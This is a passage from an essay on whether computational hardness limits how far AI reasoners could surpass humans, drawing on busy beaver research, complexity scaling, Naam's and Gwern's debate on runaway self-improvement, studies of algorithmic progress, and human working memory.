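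Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to use them. Such an ant could perhaps understand human civilization, but none has ever existed, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. Gwern also wonders how anyone would have set the ant up to use the notebooks well. The ant would be capable of universal computation, but this would be useless to an ant with an ordinary lifespan.

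In his post, DragonGod anticipates a simpler version of this objection. He replies that an ant's nervous system may well be universal hardware, but nobody can teach an ant to run programs on it, whereas people can learn. This is a fair reply, but it now relies on people's ability to learn rather than on Turing's theorem, and the theorem sets no upper limit on that ability.

The difference in speed alone can be enormous. Suppose a calculation takes 10¹⁵ elementary steps. A person who does one step a second without resting needs about 32 million years, while a machine that does a billion steps a second needs about 12 days.

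Defenders of universality reply that this is only a difference in speed, since both would arrive at the same answer. In saying so, they concede that people and machines remain as unequal as ever in what they can compute in a practical amount of time, even if both can compute the same things. DragonGod accepted in the discussion that an AI might solve problems in a reasonable time that would take human mathematicians centuries. This gap still seemed smaller to DragonGod than the one between chimpanzees and people, because people would eventually solve the problems and chimpanzees never would. That may be right as a point about kinds of minds, but a discovery centuries from now doesn't help someone who needs a vaccine this year.

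A defender can add that people own the billion-step machine and can run the calculation on it themselves, which is often true. But how much of the machine's advantage they gain by using it as a tool depends on how well people work with tools, which universality doesn't determine.

Being able to solve a problem eventually means little. Any computer science student could write a program that goes through every string of symbols in order of length and checks whether it is a proof of a given statement. If a proof exists, the program will find it, so in principle it can prove anything a mathematician can prove from the same axioms. It differs from a good mathematician only in how much search it needs. With fifty symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of a hundred characters, and most interesting proofs are much longer than that.

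The first step of the sceptical argument is therefore true, but it barely supports the conclusion. If the gain from intelligence beyond the human level is small, that must be because the remaining search grows too fast or because tools make up the difference.

### The busy beaver numbers

Neither people nor machines can solve the halting problem in general, but some reasoners can still do better on it than others. The *busy beaver numbers* show how much better. Tibor Radó introduced them in 1962 as simple examples of numbers that no single procedure can compute. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states, using only the symbols 0 and 1, can take before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros. The two-state machine shown earlier reaches this maximum, so S(2) = 6.

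*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains why no procedure gives S(n) for every n. With one, anyone could find out whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. This would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, which is impossible.

Some individual values of S can still be proved, and experts have repeatedly underestimated which ones people would manage. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Twenty years later Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and in 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. An online group called the Busy Beaver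 Challenge proved it in 2024. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes its members as mostly amateur mathematicians.

The table of a five-state machine has ten entries. Each entry is either a halt or one of twenty instructions (two symbols, two directions and five next states), which gives 21¹⁰ tables, or nearly 17 trillion. The group cut this to 181,385,789 by filling in each entry only when a running machine first needed it, which avoided separately checking tables that differ only in unused entries. Identifying the machines that halt was easy, because a computer can run 47 million steps in moments, but proving that all the others run forever was hard.

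The group wrote *deciders* for this. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) defines them as programs that take a Turing machine and return "halt", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". Each is designed to detect one kind of endless behaviour. Because a decider can return "unknown", its other answers can always be correct without contradicting Turing's theorem.

Nearly all the deciders in the final proof depend on an abstraction. A decider searches for a description of the tape that is looser than the exact contents, fits the tape at the start, and still fits after every step. If the machine cannot halt on any tape that fits, it never halts. For example, suppose a machine halts only on reading a 0 in state C. If the description guarantees that the head is always over a 1 in state C, the machine never halts, whatever the rest of the tape contains. One technique of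 this kind came from a program that Georgi Georgiev published in 2003, in about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. The group simplified and improved the technique, which then settled more than 99.87 percent of the machines that don't simply loop.

None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it falls into a loop. A computer running a billion steps a second would need more than 10³⁵ years to reach the loop, so the group could not have settled this case by running the machine step by step. The proof for another machine, Skelet #17, takes almost 7,000 lines in Coq, a program that checks proofs. A contributor known as mxdys assembled the group's whole proof in Coq. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude in July 2026 to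 translate the proof into Lean, another proof checker, for all but two machines, and the last two followed within the month.

Turing's theorem implies that these deciders will fail on some larger machines, and that any improved set will fail on others. The same is true of every reasoner, but one may settle vastly more cases than another before failing. Brady could in principle carry out any computation that the people who proved him wrong could, but they had better abstractions, faster computers and more collaborators.

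The axioms of mathematics impose another limit that people and machines share. A 25-state machine can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. Proving the value of S(25) would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. A 748-state machine can search for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can use them to prove that the search will go on forever. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, this means the value of S(748) cannot be proved in ZF.

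The limit may be much lower. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that even the twentieth Busy Beaver value is independent of set theory. In September 2026 a user on X claimed to have found a 256-state machine whose behavior cannot be settled in ZFC, which is ZF with one more axiom, after starting the project with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for that month, a formal check was still in progress. Any reasoner can get past such a limit by adopting stronger axioms, but then needs a reason to trust them.

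### Where the sixth number stands

Nobody knows S(6). According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the record holder is a machine that mxdys found in June 2025. Its running time exceeds an exponential tower of tens whose height is itself a tower of tens. The height of that second tower is a third tower, of about eight tens. No computer could run the machine to the end one step at a time, so people need mathematical shortcuts even to show that some six-state machines halt.

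In June 2024 the searchers found an obstacle of a different kind, a six-state machine they named Antihydra. Whether it halts depends on a sequence that starts at 8, with each later number found by multiplying the previous one by one and a half and rounding down. The first few terms are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and 135. Antihydra halts if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers come up about equally often, as they would by chance, this will almost certainly never happen, but nobody knows how to prove it. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Proving the value of S(6) requires determining whether Antihydra halts.

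Even so, searchers have settled most of the other machines. BusyBeaverWiki keeps a dated record of how many six-state machines remain undecided:

| Date | Undecided machines |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | 1,458,704 |
| 27 May 2023 | 181,851 |
| 13 May 2024 | 35,788 |
| 8 November 2024 | 4,408 |
| 14 November 2025 | 1,534 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
| 30 September 2026 | 797 |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 |

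Running the deciders written for five-state machines on the six-state machines cut the number of remaining cases to 35,788. Abstractions that people devised for one problem therefore removed about four-fifths of the remaining cases in a harder one. Part of the later decline is due to recent lists counting equivalent machines as one. If they were counted separately, the figure for the end of October would be 1,303.

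AI systems have contributed to the recent progress. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), mxdys used a language model in August 2026 to produce proofs for 20 machines, of which two were already confirmed and 18 were under review. The September issue attributes a clear rise in solved machines largely to AI solvers. The list shrank by 189 in October alone, far faster than the drop of 120 between the end of February and the end of June. These figures don't isolate what the AI systems added, since people were also simulating machines and submitting their own proofs.

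A variant of the problem provides a clearer example. It asks how long a machine can run before it leaves one of its states for good. This is harder in principle than the original problem, because no procedure could compute all the values even with a perfect solver for the halting problem. In August 2026, a contributor called carrino proved that the value for four states is 32,779,478, using Claude to settle the last 290 machines.

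Like Antihydra, eight other six-state machines almost certainly run forever, but nobody can prove it. Four behave much like Antihydra, and the other four are Space Needle and three machines that resemble it. Running them for longer has not helped. In September 2026 one searcher followed the sequence behind Space Needle for 100 million terms without finding the power of two that searchers were looking for. A more capable reasoner might find a short proof that people have missed, or there may be no proof from the usual axioms.

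## How much larger a problem can a stronger reasoner solve?

Extra speed has done little to settle the last six-state Turing machines, but it helps a great deal with long multiplication. How much it helps depends on how quickly the work grows with problem size. Suppose that solving an instance of size n takes T(n) steps. A reasoner who works k times as fast completes k times as many steps in the same time, so she can solve an instance of size m, where

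T(m) = k × T(n).

If the work grows as n², then m² = k × n², and m is √k times n. If the work doubles with every added element, then 2^m = k × 2^n, and m = n + log₂ k, so the extra speed adds the same number of elements whatever the size of the instance. Michael Garey and David Johnson made this contrast famous with a table in their 1979 textbook *Computers and Intractability*. The table below follows theirs for a reasoner 1,000 times as fast and adds a column for one a billion times as fast.

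| Steps needed at size n | Example | 1,000 times as fast | A billion times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | adding two n-digit numbers | 1,000 times larger | a billion times larger |
| n² | schoolbook multiplication | 31.6 times larger | 31,623 times larger |
| n³ | schoolbook multiplication of n × n matrices | 10 times larger | 1,000 times larger |
| 2^n | trying every setting of n switches | about 10 more switches | about 30 more switches |

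An ordinary computer is roughly a billion times faster than a person who does one step a second. In a day, the person can try every setting of 16 on-off switches, and the computer can do the same for 46. That is a large gain, but making the computer a billion times faster would add only another 30 switches.

Exponential growth can also be slow. If each added element multiplies the work by b, a reasoner k times as fast can handle log k / log b more elements in the same time. When each element adds one percent to the work, a reasoner a thousand times as fast can handle almost 700 more. In the queen-colouring puzzle, going from side 9 to side 10 made the search nearly fifty times as long. At that rate, the same thousandfold speedup would add fewer than two rows.

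The same calculation works for memory. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, estimate that an algorithm whose memory use grows as n² fills a one-terabyte drive at a problem size of 360,000, while one whose memory use doubles with each added element fills it at 37. A thousand times the memory would raise the first limit to about 11 million and the second to 47.

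A better procedure can help far more than extra speed. If someone can find the shortest round trip through 20 cities by checking every possible trip, working a thousand times faster would let them handle only 22. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that avoids most of this checking. They noticed that the best way to finish a trip depends on the current city and on which cities are left, but not on the order of the earlier visits. Their abstraction drops that order, which cuts the work for n cities to about n² × 2^n steps. Their method can solve the problem for 44 cities in the number of steps it takes to check every trip through 20.

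### Problems that are easy to check

Even the Held-Karp method takes exponential time, and so does every other known method that is guaranteed to find the shortest round trip. Computer scientists use three terms to classify such problems. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. *NP* is the class of problems where someone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" belongs to NP, because anyone can add up the distances on a proposed route. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip, usually called the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard.

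Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-hard problem. Nobody has proved this, and Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the study of algorithms, suspects that the two classes are the same. He doesn't expect a proof of that to be of practical use, since it could show that a fast method exists without providing one.

### Naam's argument against a runaway

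In early 2014 Ramez Naam used this kind of scaling to argue that AI would not rapidly improve itself to godlike levels. His main premise was that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". He made the argument in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, a guest post for the novelist Charlie Stross, and in a more mathematical follow-up, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. Gwern quotes both at length.

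His example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. The fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, take time proportional to the square of the molecule's size. One widely trusted method takes time proportional to the seventh power of the size, so a trillion times the computing power lets it handle molecules only about fifty times as large.

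Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is also an n² problem. He calculates that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. He gives no derivation in the passages Gwern quotes, but the figure is close to 1/√2, and a simple model produces it. In this model, designing a mind of ability N takes N² units of work, and a mind of ability A does A units of work per month. A team of ability 1 needs four months to design a mind of ability 2. In one month, that mind does two units of work, enough to design a mind of ability √2, or about 1.41, which is roughly 70 percent of its own ability.

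But the team had four months, and given the same time, the new mind does eight units of work and designs a successor of ability √8, or about 2.83, 41 percent better than itself. Gwern objects more simply that an AI can always copy itself, producing a successor 100 percent as intelligent using almost no resources.

Even with the corrected figure, growth doesn't run away. If each mind in turn gets four months, their abilities are 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. A mind of ability 4 does 16 units of work in four months, which is just enough to design an equal. This matches the results in Naam's second post, where a reader, Paul Baumbart, had calculated AI growth under several assumptions about difficulty. Growth levelled off in nearly every case where difficulty rose faster than ability. Naam mentions that the calculations leave out general improvements in computer hardware over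 time.

The levelling off depends on starting every design from scratch. If each mind instead improves on its own design, it only has to do the additional work. Going from ability N to N + 1 then takes 2N + 1 units, which a mind of ability N completes in slightly over two months. Ability therefore rises by about one unit every two months, without accelerating or levelling off. But if the difficulty doubles with every unit of ability, a mind of ability 10 needs more than eight years for the next unit, and a mind of ability 20 needs more than 4,000 years. Naam thought exponential difficulty quite likely, based on an analogy with chemistry and similar problems. Nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing a mind grows with its ability.

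Gwern also thinks that Naam sets the wrong test, because predictions of an intelligence explosion never required it to go on forever. A process that stops well above the human level could still change the world. There were diminishing returns in evolution too. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse and doesn't seem 11 times as capable, yet humans, with 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have remade the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence, but the comparison shows that a small return on each added neuron can coexist with very large effects.

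In *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, Hertling (2014) offered what he called a slight rebuttal to Naam. He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations from a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

### Gwern's eight steps

Gwern turns Naam's argument, and similar ones, into an explicit chain:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or harder.
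2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference even in the long run.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term effects.
7. If each AI has only small effects, all AIs together do too.
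8. AI will therefore have only small effects in total.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion would follow from the steps but regards each of the first five as questionable or false. The first three are about problem size, and the fourth and fifth are about how much a small advantage is worth, for instance in a competition or when it compounds. Gwern's replies to the first three begin with what NP-hard means.

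If P and NP differ, an NP-hard problem must have some difficult instances, but the instances people meet may be easy. Problem size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Gwern cites SAT solvers that work on planning problems, such as scheduling airport traffic or satellite observations. One satellite problem had nearly 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, and a solver finished it in 14.5 seconds without undoing a choice. The mutilated chessboard of side 20 has only 756 variables, yet the solver Kissat needed an enormous proof for it.

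The travelling salesman problem shows the same gap between theory and practice. For 85,900 cities, the Held-Karp method would take a number of steps nearly 26,000 digits long. But researchers have found the shortest route for an instance of that size, with locations taken from a chip design, using 136 years of processor time spread across many machines. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) notes that even this solution required an analysis adapted to that instance.

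Programs can solve such large instances because they can prove that a route is the shortest without checking the others. They first drop some of the rules for a valid round trip, which makes the problem easy, and find the shortest solution under the remaining rules. No valid round trip can be shorter than this solution, so its length is a lower bound. Where the solution breaks a dropped rule, the program restores that rule and solves the problem again, which raises the bound. When the bound reaches the length of a route already found, that route must be the shortest.

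The same kind of bound shows how close an approximate answer is to the best one. Gwern gives the example of a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world. By 2007 researchers had found a route within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length, although nobody knew the shortest route. Accepting a tiny error thus makes it possible to handle over twenty times as many cities as the largest exact solution Gwern mentions.

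This is a strong reply to the second step, but it also partly supports the sceptic. The world tour is already within 0.0474 percent of the optimum, so no reasoner could shorten it by more than that. A stronger reasoner might plan routes through far more cities, but it could improve very little on any instance where people's approximations are already this close.

Good approximations are not available for every problem. Li and colleagues surveyed 118 important problems in computer science and found that approximation had brought significant improvements for only about a fifth of them. Of the problems that take more than polynomial time to solve exactly, between a quarter and a third have a polynomial-time approximation. Even then, the guarantee can be weak. For example, one version of the set cover problem asks for the fewest fire stations that can reach every house in a region. With a million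 houses, a fast method can guarantee an answer within about 14 times the minimum, and no fast method can guarantee much better unless P equals NP or something close to it holds.

Li and colleagues infer that we should doubt machine learning will find good approximations for all problems. But their survey counted only algorithms whose running time and error researchers have analysed. Many programs that plan routes through millions of cities work very well without a useful guarantee in advance. The survey is therefore better evidence about what can be guaranteed than about how well a strong reasoner can do on the instances it encounters.

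Complexity theory also ignores constant factors. If one method takes n² steps and another takes a million times n², the theory puts them in the same class. Gwern points out that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude. When work grows as n², a thousandfold speed-up makes it possible to solve an instance about 30 times as large in the same time. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Scott Aaronson argues that whether P equals NP has no bearing on the difference between people and machines, because both would face the same limit, and a machine could surpass people just by having better imperfect methods.

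Finally, a capable agent can get more resources. Naam holds the amount of computation fixed in his second post, and Gwern replies that a powerful AI could use thousands or millions of times as many processors. The extra processors would help a lot with the problems in the first three rows of the table but little with those in the last. Li and colleagues report that running a calculation in parallel rarely speeds it up more than a millionfold, even on a supercomputer. If the work doubles with every added element, a millionfold speedup makes room for only about 20 more elements. The reply about resources is therefore Gwern's weakest reply on size when a problem is truly exponential. The replies about typical instances and approximate answers are stronger, because there Gwern questions whether the problem people need to solve is exponential at all.

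### Problems that stay hard

Complexity theorists can accept all of these replies and still say that some problems are hard in practice. Even typical instances can be hard. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, for a common kind of random SAT puzzle with no solution, resolution, a standard proof method, nearly always needs an exponentially long proof. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow roughly exponentially at first, so measuring a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast only by the time an error takes to double about ten times. Probably no computer that anyone could build could work out who wins an arbitrary Go position under perfect play, though a program can beat every human player without doing so.

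Cryptography depends on this kind of difficulty. Each bit added to a key doubles the work of trying every key. If an attacker becomes a billion times as fast, the defender can restore the old margin by adding 30 bits, which takes very little extra computation. This protects the weaker side because, as the last row of the table shows, even a large speedup only slightly increases the size of the problem an attacker can solve.

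Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory and writes for the investment firm Pebblebed, makes a general argument from this in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence, because the word has no technical definition, whereas hardness is a technically defined property of the problem and so applies to every possible solver, however clever. Adams concludes that hard problems will limit a superintelligence just as they limit people. He suggests using such problems to contain AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages, but acknowledges that he has not worked out how to apply cryptography to AI safety.

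Adams is right that complexity theory is a better basis for claims about limits than intuitions about a godlike mind. But his three examples of hard problems illustrate Gwern's point that an NP-hard problem may be quite manageable in practice. The examples are planning a round trip, finding values that make a logical formula true, and packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. All three are NP-hard, yet people routinely solve large instances of the first two, and polynomial-time methods for the third can come as close to the best answer as anyone wants.

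NP-hardness is also not enough for the cryptographic part of the argument, because a code has to be hard to break for nearly every key, and NP-hardness guarantees only that some instances are hard. Much of today's encryption relies on factoring being difficult, but most experts don't think factoring is NP-hard. A large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently, though Adams limits his claim to machines that work on the same principles as current computers.

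Gwern also doubts that the hardness of a problem does much to stop an attacker. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency often got around strong codes without breaking them. It intercepted computers in the mail and planted hardware in them, tapped cables where companies sent data unencrypted, and obtained secret keys. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. One could reply that a strong code on a simple device behind a locked door would still limit attackers by forcing them to break in physically, although that limit depends on the door as much as on the code.

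Adams's argument rules out an all-powerful AI, but it leaves open how far an AI could surpass people before the remaining search becomes too large.

### Better algorithms for old problems

So far, only k has changed in the formula. People have also reduced T(n) itself by inventing better algorithms, often long after the problem was stated exactly. These improvements give some idea of how much a reasoner can still gain on a problem that is well understood.

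One example is the problem of finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For 3, −5, 4, 2, −1, 6, −9, the answer is the stretch from 4 to 6, which adds up to 11. When Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977, the obvious method was to add up every stretch separately, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years he had reduced this to n², and Michael Shamos to n log n. In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that goes through the list only once. At each number, it records the largest sum of any stretch that ends there, which is either the number alone or the number plus the sum recorded at the previous number, whichever is larger. The largest recorded sum is the largest for the whole list.

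For a list of a million numbers, the first method takes about 10¹⁸ steps, while Kadane's answers the same question in about a million. At a billion steps a second, the first method would take about 32 years and Kadane's about a thousandth of a second. In the time the first method needs for 10,000 numbers, Kadane's can handle a trillion.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied whether such leaps are common. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 *algorithm families*, each made up of algorithms that solve the same problem exactly. To measure the gain in speed at a fixed problem size n, they divided the first algorithm's worst-case number of steps by the best one's, then converted the ratio into a yearly rate. They chose not to measure how much larger a problem the best algorithm could solve, which would have required assumptions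 about the computing power available.

About half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, mostly because someone had replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. Progress also looked better on larger problems:

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
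|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

This pattern follows from the mathematics, because going from n² steps to n saves a factor of n, which is a thousand at size 1,000 and a billion at size 1 billion. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* puts the typical growth rate of algorithms within a factor of two of the rate for hardware. Sherry and Thompson's results suggest that a typical rate is of little use when half the algorithm families barely improve and a seventh improve much faster.

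Their method misses some useful progress. They counted an improvement from one exponential algorithm to another as zero, since both are impractical at a size of a million, so the advance from 20 cities to 44 would not count. They also left out approximate algorithms and improvements that help only on typical instances.

Solvers for *linear programs*, which find the best plan under constraints such as limited staff and materials, have become much faster on typical instances. A 2010 report to the US president cited the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms by about 43,000, for a combined speedup of about 43 million. Sherry and Thompson caution that the report based its broad claim about algorithms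 on this one kind of problem. Still, the example shows that people can keep greatly improving a practical method decades after its invention.

### How much room is left?

The discovery of faster exact algorithms has slowed. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, reports that a third of the existing families improved in the 1970s but only 7 percent in the 2010s. To find out whether people were running out of possible improvements, she compared the best known algorithm for each of the 113 families with the best *lower bound*, a number of steps that no algorithm for the problem can beat.

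Sorting shows how a lower bound works. A list of n different items can be in n! possible orders. Each comparison of two items has two outcomes, so it can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders still possible. Any method that relies on comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(n!) of them in the worst case, which is about 18.49 million for a million items. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them into larger ones, needs at most about 18.95 million, so a superintelligence that sorted by comparison could reduce that worst case by less than 2.5 percent.

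Liu found that the best algorithm matches the lower bound, apart from constant factors, in 64 percent of the families. Another 15 percent have only a small gap, and just four families have room for an exponential improvement. Rome and colleagues repeated the 64 percent figure in December 2025, but Li and colleagues, citing the same line of work in May 2026, put the share at around half. Memory use has improved even less often. Rome and colleagues found no improvement since the first algorithm in nearly 80 percent of 118 families, and think the first algorithm may often have been optimal in its memory use.

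These figures support the sceptic on well-studied problems. On most of them, no reasoner will ever find an exact method whose running time grows more slowly in the worst case. An optimal algorithm can still take exponential time, in which case no one can solve large instances. Some of the lower bounds also depend on unproven conjectures, such as the one for *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another. An n² method has existed since 1968, but the 2015 results showing that it is essentially optimal assume a conjecture about the difficulty of SAT. Liu treats such conjectures as true because most computer scientists believe them.

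A lower bound also applies only to the problem as stated and the operations allowed. The bound for sorting applies when the only way to learn about the items is to compare them. But to sort a million people by age in years, one can put each person's card on a pile for that age, which takes about a million steps and no comparisons. The bound is still true for sorting by comparison, but it doesn't limit this method, which uses the age itself to decide where each card goes. A reasoner who spots this kind of extra structure in a problem can gain much more than one who works on an optimal algorithm for the general case.

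Sherry and Thompson also chose problems that textbook writers considered important and that generations of computer scientists have worked on, so little room for improvement should remain. The 64 percent figure doesn't cover problems in biology or engineering that nobody has yet stated in a form an algorithm could solve. Even in computer science, people and AI systems such as AlphaEvolve still find improvements, often in constant factors or for particular problem sizes, which Liu's comparison leaves out.

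*Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (October 2026) studies how to find the item of a given rank in a small set using as few comparisons as possible. It improves on earlier methods for several cases and attributes much of the remaining gap to search strategy. Earlier programs tried only a few promising comparisons at each point or computed more than they needed. The new search finds good methods with little computation because it checks only whether some method stays within a fixed number of comparisons, and can return to an early choice before it has fully ruled out the current one.

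Proving that no better method exists still takes a lot of computation. Ruling out every method that uses one comparison fewer than the optimum took about 100 to 300 times as much work for each item added to the set. At that rate, a reasoner a thousand times as fast could handle a set with one more item. No one yet knows whether 28 comparisons are enough to find the 8th smallest of 16 items.

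## Do notebooks and computers give people the same advantages?

François Chollet claims that people can get most of the advantages of machines, including unlimited working memory, through external tools. He relies on the idea that a faster computer makes its owner faster by the same factor on any work she can hand over to it. He is largely right about speed and recall, since anyone with a laptop can multiply thousand-digit numbers in an instant or find a sentence in a book they read ten years ago. Working memory is harder to extend, because a tool would have to increase how much a person can think about at one time.

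### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory holds what someone is thinking about at the moment, such as the partial results in a mental sum. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate, and that the real limit is three to five *chunks*. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* uses the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks for someone who recognises each group.

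The two figures differ partly because they come from different tests. People can keep more items in mind by silently repeating them. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people who were free to do this recalled six to eight items. When the experimenters prevented it, people recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a familiar pair. Capacity also depends on the material, ranging from about eight digits to one or two shaded cubes.

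Keeping track of how items relate is harder than remembering the items. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019), people memorised lists of words and were then tested on words picked at random. As the lists grew longer, people increasingly confused one word on the list with another, but they very rarely gave a word that wasn't on it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged.

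Graeme Halford and colleagues tested more directly how people handle relations between variables in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). People had to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others, as when a drug works better in older men than in younger men, but worse in older women than in younger women. They were slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing.

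People get around these limits by chunking. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than novices do. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* describes a theory in which masters hold no more chunks than novices, but their chunks contain more pieces. Shuffling the pieces breaks up most of the familiar groups and removes most of the advantage. Some of it remains because small patterns still turn up by chance. In *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) found a moderate correlation between skill and memory for random material across many fields. Practice can greatly improve chunking. In *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, Chase and Ericsson trained one person for 18 months, and the number of digits he could repeat rose from 7 to 70 with no sign of levelling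 off.

Chunks can also contain other chunks, as paragraphs contain phrases, words and letters. If every chunk holds four smaller ones, one chunk five levels up stands for 1,024 items. The new variables in Stephen Cook's pigeonhole proof work in much the same way, since each abbreviates several older ones.

The drawback is that a chunk hides its parts. *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates this with velocity, which is distance divided by time. A driver can read it off a dial as a single quantity, which is all she needs to obey a speed limit. But to work out how her speed would change if she covered the same distance in less time, she has to unpack the chunk and hold three quantities in mind again. An abstraction therefore relieves working memory only as long as the relations it leaves out don't matter.

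### What tools add

Writing stores results and also reduces how much a person has to keep in mind. In long multiplication on paper, a person needs to think about only two digits and a carry at a time, however long the numbers are. The layout on the page shows where each digit belongs, which is the kind of information that Oberauer's subjects lost.

Computer algebra does the same for formulas. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay spent about twenty years working out a formula for the Moon's position by hand. In 1970 André Deprit, Jacques Henrard and Arnold Rom repeated the algebra on a computer in about twenty hours and found only a few mistakes in his work.

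With a simulation, people can find out what millions of interacting parts do without thinking about them all at once. A meteorologist writes down how one patch of air affects its neighbours, and the computer applies the rule to every patch at every moment. Teams can divide a problem in a similar way. About a hundred mathematicians classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Their proof runs to more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of papers, and hardly anyone has read all of it.

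All of these tools depend on somebody first finding a way to split the problem into parts small enough for one person, or simple enough for a program. Chollet's claim is therefore strongest for problems that people already know how to split.

### Five hundred variables

Alex Towell argues that someone with five hundred variables in a notebook will miss any pattern that exists in all five hundred together but not in any seven of them. Seven is Miller's figure for how many items people can hold in mind at once. Halford's results suggest that the limit for relating variables is closer to four, which makes Towell's objection stronger.

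Suppose people set 500 switches at random, and a lamp is lit whenever an odd number of them are on. Watching only 499 of the switches reveals nothing about the lamp, so someone who studied a few at a time would never find the pattern. But a person who knows the rule can predict the lamp with almost no working memory. She starts with "even" and goes along the row, changing her answer between "even" and "odd" at each switch that is on.

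Now suppose that only some of the switches affect the lamp, and nobody knows which. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sets, but a person with a computer can still find the right one. Each record of the switches and the lamp gives one equation, and slightly more than 500 random records are usually enough to solve for the switches that matter. The standard method, which eliminates one unknown at a time, takes tens of millions of simple steps. But if the lamp gives the wrong signal one time in ten, nobody knows an efficient method, and even a reasoner with a vast working memory would have to find one.

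People can solve some problems that involve hundreds of interacting variables if they have a procedure that deals with a few variables at a time. Towell's objection holds where they have no such procedure. Five hundred variables form about 2.6 billion groups of four, so a person who spent a minute on each group would need almost 5,000 years, and she would still miss any pattern that involves five variables.

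### Protein structure

Towell's main example is protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once in the chain, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but finding it by experiment takes months or years. By 2021 experimenters had worked out about 100,000 structures, but biologists knew billions of sequences. Researchers had been trying to predict the shape from the sequence for more than fifty years.

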